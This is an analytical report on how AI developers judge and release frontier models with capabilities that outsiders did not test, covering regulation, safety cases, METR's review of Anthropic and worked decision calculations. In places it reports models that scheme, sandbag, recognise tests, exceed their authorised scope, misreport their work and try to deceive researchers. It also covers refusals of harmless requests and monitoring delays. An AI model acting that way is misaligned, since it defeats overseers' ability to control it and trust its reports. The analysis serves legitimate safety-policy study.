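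The Code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues say it doesn't define what that means in practice. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods, which they match to their three levels of access. On that reading, black-box access with minimal information would sometimes be enough.

A signatory that uses no outside evaluators has to justify this in a report to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may not learn why outsiders didn't test a model.

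#### California and New York

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators. If it does, it doesn't have to list the domains they left out, so it could mention outside testing without revealing that the testing covered only cyber attacks.

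The Act does address internal use. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. These summaries do not go to the public, and the developer can do the assessments on its own.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure by developers.

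#### The White House accord and AEF-1

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers' executives signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls and a board committee as well as an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI describes its commitment as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could keep that commitment without letting anyone outside test what its model can do in biology or chemistry.

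Evaluators have begun to set their own standards. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For example, testers must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. The forum lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters, and Transluce plans to use the standard to describe its conditions at OpenAI.

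A standard like this helps readers compare completed evaluations, but it doesn't help them judge which evaluations should have been done, because it applies only once a developer and a tester have agreed on what to test. A developer could fully meet the standard in an external test for deception and still commission no external test for chemical weapons risks.

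## Estimating a capability that outsiders did not test

Outside testing always leaves gaps, so anyone deciding whether to release a model has to estimate some of its abilities from other evidence. The fourth premise of the argument for release is that this evidence puts a bound on each untested capability. A capability is untested if no outsider has tested it on the released model, even if the developer has. A best guess is not enough to set a bound, because a model that is probably weak at chemistry may still have a one-in-five chance of being strong.

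Developers mostly rely on four inferences, each with an assumption that is easy to overlook.

| Inference | What it assumes | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger relative was not dangerous, so this model isn't | The relative is also stronger at this particular task, and has similar tools, training and tendencies | Run a short version of the test on both models |
| The model lacks a skill that the harm requires | Nobody can cause the harm without that skill, and the model really lacks it | Look for past cases of similar harm without the skill |
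| The model's general ability predicts its dangerous ability | The two rise together at a known rate | See how well general scores predicted earlier models' results on the same test |
| The developer tested for the danger and found little | The developer looked in the right places and would report a bad result | Have outsiders rerun or review part of the work |

### From a similar model

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its assessment of automated research on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It covered its other models in one sentence, saying they had weaker general capabilities. For chemical and biological weapons, it gave every derivative of a model the same level of safeguards as the original.

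This inference works well when a harm requires many skills at once. To automate a research team's work, a model needs to plan, write code, interpret results and keep going for weeks. A model that is worse than Opus 4.6 at nearly all of these is very unlikely to succeed where Opus 4.6 fails.

Narrow skills are less predictable. On one of the long virology tasks in Anthropic's report, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, higher than Opus 4.6. The small, fast Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on the same task and beat Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered the most capable of the models with its lighter safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards on these tasks was 0.8. Each score is the best of five attempts, so luck may explain some of the differences. Anthropic sensibly reported the highest score that any model in each group achieved, but a developer that tested only its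 flagship would have missed such results.

A weaker model's results also can't set an upper limit on a stronger model's capability. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The uplift was about 2.5 times, a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, and the old result suggests only that the newer model's uplift is probably at least as large. Anthropic didn't use that result to argue for lighter safeguards on Opus 4.6, which already had the stronger ones.

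Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic tested variants that it had trained to refuse fewer requests, and found that in some cases they had also become more compliant in areas it hadn't targeted. It found little or no change in deception and sabotage. Without testing the variants, Anthropic could not have known which tendencies would change.

A model's general capability is an especially poor guide to its propensity for unsafe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents tend to misuse dangerous capabilities when they can, found that models' scores were largely unrelated to their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had one of the highest propensities, while Claude Sonnet 4 also ranked highly but had a much lower one. These models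 come from different companies, and models from the same family may well be more alike, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a weaker model to behave better.

### From a missing prerequisite

A model can't cause a harm that requires a skill it lacks. Google reasons this way about AI research, treating low scores on RE-Bench's narrow set of tasks as a sign that its models are unlikely to accelerate research much.

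Suppose that before testing, a model has a 20% chance of being able to accelerate research substantially. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would score high on the benchmark, compared with 10% of models without it. A low score then reduces the chance to about 1.4%.

Now suppose that models have become good at short, well-defined tasks in general, so that 90% of those that can't accelerate research also score high. A high score then raises the chance from 20% to only about 21%. The figures are invented, but they show that a high score on a narrow test need not be alarming. The developer is about as uncertain as it was before the test, but it can no longer rely on the argument that kept the estimate low.

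The developer can then look for another skill that the model still lacks. Google did this for cyber attacks. After its tests of single bottlenecks, it added simulations of whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. That restored the argument for one model, but Google will need harder challenges once a model starts to complete these. Such tests will be much harder to write for AI research.

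The attacker may also lack a prerequisite, such as the materials for a weapon. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its February report because the materials are so hard to get. For chemical weapons, it argued that a catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. That argument is fairly good for a lone attacker but fails for a group that can prepare many attacks in secret.

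#### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed, also relies on the model lacking abilities it would need to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and it uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

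Barrett and colleagues praised the case for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but found that its scope was hard to pin down:

- **Purpose.** They couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- **Harm.** The case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
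- **System.** It doesn't explain whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and other software around it.
- **Setting.** It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.
- **Combined risks.** It seems to leave out harm from a person misusing a model that is also scheming.
- **Expiry.** It doesn't describe what new behaviour would make it invalid, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities it says the model lacks, because they make products more useful.

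The reviewers also looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One is that severe harm may not require great stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but a single change got past ordinary checks and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

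Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than CrowdStrike. Both incidents were also accidents, and a safety case about scheming doesn't have to show that accidents are impossible. But if an honest mistake can pass ordinary oversight and cause that much damage, a deliberate act by a model might too, even if the model is far less stealthy than the best humans.

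Even if stealth and situational awareness are necessary, Google still has to show that the model lacks them. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use. Google had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It acknowledged some reasons its case might fail and predicted that the case would hold for the near future anyway, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

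These objections also apply to Gemini 3 Pro, because Google cited the model's lack of the same two abilities to discount the deception that outsiders had found. Google's conclusion may still be right. The model solved only 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and also did badly on stealth, so it was fairly far from having either ability. But the review suggests that Google should have claimed less about what those scores rule out.

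### From general capability

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a developer might predict an untested ability from a general index or from the trend over time. A simplified version of the statistics behind this is

*S* = *a* + *bG* + *e*

where *S* is a model's score on a particular test and *G* is its general capability. The number *a* depends on how easy the test is, *b* on how strongly its scores rise with general capability, and *e* is the model's particular strength or weakness on that test.

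To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers need results from models that have already taken the test. If nobody has tested any model for a danger, researchers can't predict a score for it, however precisely they know *G*. Even with many past results, they can't know a new model's *e* until someone tests that model.

Predictions of a model's score on a dangerous-capability test can be far off even when the score correlates strongly with general capability. If the correlation is 0.8, the typical prediction error is still 60% as large as the overall spread of scores. If the errors are normally distributed, a model predicted to score one typical error below the danger level has about a 16% chance of reaching it.

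Recent research has improved such predictions, mostly for ordinary benchmarks. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines two existing approaches. One explains scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, and the other predicts scores from trends across models of different sizes. The thesis argues that both tend to confuse a model's size with its ability. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the combined method was better than existing trend-based methods at predicting scores for models unlike those it was fitted to. But a method that predicts exam-style scores may do much worse at predicting whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

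Scores from tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to combine into a separate index. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, points out that benchmarks usually cover different models and use different procedures, scales and samples. A regulator therefore can't simply add a score for hazardous knowledge to a score for complying under pressure. *FUSE* tests each model on three stages of misuse with one procedure, but it leaves out long autonomous tasks, coordination between agents and carrying out plans in the physical world.

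A capability index can understate gains in a particular skill. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's normal progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic wanted Model 2 for specialised work and so didn't give it many general skills. The index also has wide error bars, so the real difference in general ability could be larger. Either way, someone who relied on the index alone would have expected almost no change in the ability that matters most for automated research.

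General capability is a better guide when a developer uses it to justify adding safeguards. After Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, it applied them to every later model with similar or greater general capability. If one of those models is poor at biology, the unnecessary safeguards slightly inconvenience some users. Anthropic reserves its more expensive uplift trials for models below that level, because it relies on direct evidence to decide whether a model can be released with lighter safeguards.

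### From the developer's own tests

A developer can usually test more deeply than outsiders because it has the model for longer, can remove the safeguards and can watch how its own staff use it. Its results are most credible when they are unwelcome to the developer, as when OpenAI's own experts reached a more alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities than the outside tester Irregular did.

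Reassuring results are harder to interpret because the developer wants to release the model and can make an honest mistake about where to look. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping with chemical and biological weapons as very low, partly because of classifiers that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logs that would have led to a review.

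Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It raised its February rating to low and said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Although this was a failure of safeguards rather than capability testing, it shows how a careful internal assessment can leave out a whole part of the company. An outsider who tested the public model would also have missed the gap, because finding it required asking where else the model was running.

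An internal conclusion also depends on the developer's definition of danger. In its August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help" an attacker to one that could replace scarce human experts. It said its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a reader who saw only "threshold not reached" in this report and an earlier one would not know that the threshold had changed.

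### METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic used all four inferences in the part of its February report that deals with automated research, and METR has published a detailed review of the argument. The worry is that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between or within countries, or gives a misaligned model access to powerful new technology. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe of this kind as very low. Its argument had four steps:

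1. Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research.
2. AI research is an early proxy for research in other important fields.
3. A model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind for now.
4. Anthropic's other models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

#### The evidence

The capability tests had little room left to measure improvement. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. It solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software engineering problems.

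Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. Staff said it couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the company it would need to set priorities. Their median estimate was that it made them 100% more productive.

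METR saw material that Anthropic had not published, including the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of progress. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and agreed that the overall risk was very low. It counted Anthropic's index results and examples of the model's mistakes as meaningful evidence for this, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to support the rating.

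#### What METR found weak

METR's most telling criticism is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. All 16 could have put the chance at 45% and the result would have looked just as reassuring.

Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of these conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any errors in the other direction went uncorrected. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule a risk level in or out. METR doubted, based on its earlier experiments, that people can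 judge how much AI affects their work.

METR had two objections to the argument itself. The first was that Anthropic gave no explicit reason to think that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to check. The second was that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

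METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

#### What changed in the update

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood in late April, and the update allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The main correction is that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements staff were asked to imagine, which slightly overstated the result.

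With these corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR's criticisms of the reasoning remained, because better reporting couldn't make the survey more informative. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version.

#### Where the reassurance came from

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had its own measurements of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

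This is good evidence about automated research, since a company that had automated a whole field would struggle to hide it and would probably want to advertise it. It is weaker evidence about abilities someone might use in secret. It also arrives too late to inform the original release, so METR's agreement in spring doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February.

METR's point about partial automation soon became a practical concern. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic thought AI was making its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer showed improvements. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2 and has no plans to release it. Without a release, the model will not build up the kind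 of public record that helped reassure METR about Opus 4.6.

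## Deciding on release when capabilities are untested

The fifth premise of the argument for release is that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, given the safeguards. Estimates of an untested capability are often rough, so a developer may have to make the release decision without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses the model, wait for a test, or release the model and accept the risk.

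### Three states of evidence

A developer should first record what it knows about each dangerous capability. The evidence can be in one of three states:

| State | What it means | What the developer can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and below the threshold | A test that would probably have revealed the capability didn't find it | The tested version probably lacks the capability |
| Tested and inconclusive | The results can't rule the capability in or out | The model may have it |
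| Untested | No outsider has tested the released model for it | Only what other evidence supports |

A clean result from a weak test is inconclusive. When external testers have not tested a capability, the developer can justify a release with its own results if they are good enough, but it has to say that it is relying on them.

The most serious mistake is to record an untested capability as below the threshold. This is easy to do because "no test showed that the model reached the threshold" is true whether the model tested below the threshold or was never tested. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, Google deems a model's risk acceptable if an assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels. That rule makes sense only if someone has checked for each capability. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence"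 among the common reasoning flaws that outside reviewers can find in a safety argument.

Suppose a developer tests a model for biological and cyber risks but not chemical ones, and writes "threshold not reached" for all three in its summary. The people who approve the release see no reason to pay for chemical safeguards. The next version is only slightly more capable, so the developer relies on the earlier assessment instead of repeating it. After several releases, the company may believe it has a long record of safe results on chemical risks, although nobody has ever tested for them.

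Google's reassessment rule could carry a mistake of this kind into later versions. Since April 2026, even a materially better version needs a full assessment only if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If one of those reasons was a test that never took place, there is no result for the new version to undermine, so the missing test may not prompt a full assessment.

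A summary can easily show that a question is still open. In its results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind included a column for whether the model had reached each threshold. For CBRN, it wrote that it needed more evaluation to find out and that safeguards were in place in the meantime.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Developers know that their measurements are imperfect and that models improve between assessments, so they try to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. It also applies a safety margin when judging whether a model has already reached one. If Google can't rule this out, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards.

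A hypothetical example shows how an alert threshold differs from a safety margin. Suppose a score of 60 marks the dangerous level, models typically gain 10 points between assessments, and a measured score can be 5 points too low. The developer could set its alert threshold at 50, because a model with that score might reach 60 before the next assessment. With a safety margin of 5 points, it would treat a model that scored 55 as possibly dangerous already, because the true score could be 60.

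In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for CBRN, AI research and misalignment. These are lower than its main thresholds and concern significant rather than severe harm. Google can also test more often or adjust an alert threshold if models are improving too fast for the existing buffer. It can adjust an alert threshold even after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the main threshold. This makes sense when the alert threshold was set too low, but it also lets a company that wants to release a model change the threshold that the model has just reached. Publishing the old threshold and the reason for the change would let outsiders judge whether it was justified.

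OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's management decides.

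The framework puts autonomous replication and sandbagging in a separate research category for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well or can't yet test properly. This is understandable, because a threshold that nobody can measure would be hard to apply, but it means that OpenAI has the fewest obligations for the capabilities with the weakest tests. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

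Neither alert thresholds nor safety margins help much with an untested capability. A developer can't add 5 points to a score it doesn't have.

### What developers have done

Developers have five main options: assume the model has crossed the capability threshold, delay release until the test is done, limit who can use the model or which tools it can use, release in stages with monitoring, or release the model and disclose what wasn't tested. They often combine several. The table shows what prompted some well-known decisions.

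| Model | What prompted the decision | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Inconclusive results on CBRN weapons | Treated the threshold as crossed |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Inconclusive evidence on biology | Treated the threshold as crossed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Worrying CBRN results and an unfinished assessment | Released it with extra safeguards |
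| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Inconclusive evidence on cyber attacks | Treated the threshold as crossed |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Worrying cyber results | Limited who could use it |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Inconclusive, then worrying, cyber results | Ran more tests, then released it with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Worrying behaviour in internal tests | Cancelled the release |
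| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | No outside testing | Released it and stated the gap |
| Grok 4 (2025) | No radiological or nuclear evaluation | Released it and stated the gap |

Developers took precautions when a test had given them some reason to worry, but released the model when the test was missing. Deep Think comes closest to an exception, because Google DeepMind took precautions before finishing its assessment, but it already had worrying results. This is a small sample of prominent cases, and companies are more likely to publicise their precautions than their omissions. Still, the pattern is perverse, because a developer that tests for a danger may have to pay for safeguards it would have avoided by not testing.

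#### Treat the threshold as crossed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against the theft of a model's weights and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Opus 4 did so much better on the most important tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out the need.

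Anthropic's policy let it use a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model required one. It also gave a practical reason for doing so early, which was to have time to develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. It called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, so later evidence could in principle have led it to lift the protections.

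OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent. In the July 2025 system card, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for "High" capability as a precaution. In February 2026, it took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind protected Deep Think with training and filters to prevent dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse, and limits or bans for abusive accounts. It also tested whether people could get around these measures and wrote an internal safety case for them. Google later found that the model was below the threshold, but nobody knew this when the model came out, so the finding doesn't make the precautions a mistake.

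This option lets a developer release a model before testing is finished, which probably explains its popularity. But the developer needs to have suitable safeguards ready and know which danger they are for. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from lying to its users. The developer also has less reason to finish the test once the safeguards are in place, so it may not notice when a later model reaches a higher capability threshold that requires stronger ones.

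#### Wait for the test

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acted before it was certain, monitoring all use of Astra with tools and keeping many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also ran more evaluations. On 1 September, 25 days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Because it waited, OpenAI had a clear though unwelcome result instead of an inconclusive one, and could design the release accordingly.

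OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and says that the stricter security caused great cost and delay to its research. Some of the paused work was safety research, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved jobs to the new systems. The extra monitoring mattered because delaying a public release doesn't remove the danger inside the company, where staff and automated systems may still be using the model.

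OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but did not. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

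People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help. A tendency to exceed its authority would have been most dangerous in that kind of work. Safeguards designed to prevent human misuse would not have solved the problem, because the user might have asked for something harmless.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found it less severe in the new models, but without a published limit on such behaviour, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI stopped one release and not the other.

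#### Limit users or tools

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. On 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which had similar capabilities. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version without the strict biology and cyber safeguards. Restricting Mythos Preview gave Anthropic about two months to prepare a safer public version. Despite these precautions, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days.

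A developer can also postpone an assessment because a release is small. Google's framework lets the company skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The responsible staff must first judge that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is a good way to reason about an untested capability because it assumes the worst. It stops working if the group of testers grows and nobody repeats the judgement.

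Limiting who can use a model works best against misuse. It protects less against a model that acts outside its instructions, since this can happen to trusted users too. Limiting the model's tools is more useful in that case. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided about each remaining job separately.

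#### Release in stages with monitoring

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external release, it adds protections against misuse. Each stage can reveal problems before more people depend on the model. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both went to limited groups of outside users before wider release.

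A staged release reduces the harm from an untested capability only if someone notices a problem in time to stop the rollout. OpenAI's monitoring system for research is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is quick for a human investigation, but a fast AI agent could do a lot in that time.

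Staged release works poorly for some dangers. An attack on a computer network may leave evidence within hours, so the developer can close the account and fix the safeguard. Someone who learns how to make a biological weapon keeps that knowledge after losing access, and the first clear sign of misuse might be an attack many months later. A first stage with no sign of misuse would therefore be reassuring about cyber attacks but not about biological weapons.

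#### Release and state the gap

Statements like Google's about its Flash models and xAI's about Grok 4 stop readers from mistaking a missing test for a clean result, though they don't reduce the danger. A customer who knows a test is missing can decide not to use the model for sensitive work, and a government with the right experts can offer to run the test.

This may be enough if the capability is very unlikely or the harm would be small. When severe harm is plausible, the developer should also explain why it released the model without testing for the capability and when it expects results.

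### A worked decision

A simple calculation can show when a missing test matters. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its model could help with a certain kind of attack. If the model has this capability and the developer releases it without safeguards, there is a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion. Safeguards would remove 80% of it, or $800 million, and would cost $50 million, including lost sales. If *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, the safeguards are worth their cost when

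*p* × $800 million > $50 million

which means when *p* is more than 6.25%.

Before any test, the developer puts *p* at 10%, so it should use the safeguards. It then considers two tests. Both wrongly raise an alarm for 5% of models that lack the capability, but a deep test catches 80% of the models that have it, while a shallow one catches only 30%. If a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

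0.10 × (1 − *s*) / [0.10 × (1 − *s*) + 0.90 × 0.95]

| Evidence | Probability of the capability | Expected harm that safeguards would prevent | Use safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 10% | $80 million | Yes |
| Clean result, shallow test | 7.6% | $61 million | Yes |
| Clean result, deep test | 2.3% | $18 million | No |

The shallow test has no value for this decision, because the developer should keep the safeguards whether or not the result is clean. A clean result brings the probability that the model is dangerous below 6.25% only if the test catches more than about 43% of dangerous models.

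In this calculation, a developer that recorded an untested capability as below the threshold would save $50 million on safeguards but add $80 million in expected harm, making the decision $30 million worse on average.

The deep test is worth up to about $28 million here, because it will probably save the developer the cost of the safeguards. But if the test takes two weeks and each day of delay costs $5 million, waiting would cost $70 million, and the developer would do better to release the model with the safeguards and run the test afterwards. If no adequate safeguards existed, the developer would not have this option, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

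#### How fragile the numbers are

Changing the assumptions can reverse the decision. If the possible harm were $50 billion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability would double to 12.5%, and the untested model would not need the safeguards. If the harm were $500 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 1.25%, and a clean result from the deep test would not justify dropping them. If the harm stayed at $100 billion but the starting probability were 30%, a clean deep test would lower the probability only to 8.3%, which is above the 6.25% break-even.

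The share of dangerous models that a test catches is perhaps the hardest number to estimate. To measure it, researchers would need to run the test on many models they already knew were dangerous. The share can also fall as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so a test that was deep enough for GPT-6 Astra may not be deep enough for GPT-6.2 Astra.

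The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, safeguards would be worth their cost to it only when the capability was more than 62.5% likely. For the public, the threshold would still be 6.25%. This gap is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the company selling the model.

The result of such a calculation is only a rough estimate, useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the decision. If the safeguards are worthwhile under every plausible set of numbers, the developer doesn't need to wait for better estimates. If the decision depends on how likely the model is to have the capability, a more thorough test may be worth the money.

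### Objections to precaution

#### It blocks useful work

Safeguards sometimes stop people from doing harmless things. In an automated test of whether models follow instructions while staying safe, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company said Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, which it counted as failures to follow instructions. Refusing to answer a virologist's question about an ordinary experiment harms the virologist, and might also harm patients who would have benefited from the research.

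The calculation should include these costs. If the safeguards in the example also blocked $150 million of valuable work, their total cost would be $200 million, and they would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 25%. The developer could lower the cost by blocking fewer topics or by giving verified researchers a less restricted version. It could also set a date for reviewing the safeguards, which would make them easier to justify, and remove any that a deep test shows to be unnecessary.

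#### Every model has untested abilities

No set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, so a rule against releasing models with any untested capability would prevent all releases. A developer can instead concentrate on the capabilities that the model might plausibly have and that could cause severe harm. In the worked example, a capability with a probability of 0.1% would not justify $50 million of safeguards, whether or not anyone had tested for it.

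The objection is stronger for dangers that nobody has thought of, because a developer can't estimate their probability or choose safeguards for them. Staged release and broad monitoring are more useful for these dangers than another test of a familiar one. But unavoidable gaps don't excuse the lack of a chemistry test that testers already know how to run.

#### Rivals will not wait

A cautious developer may lose customers to a less careful one without making the world any safer. Google allows for this in its framework. It considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

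That may be true of one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The argument also requires evidence about both models. When nobody has tested the rival's model for chemical weapons capabilities either, Google can't know that the two are similarly capable.

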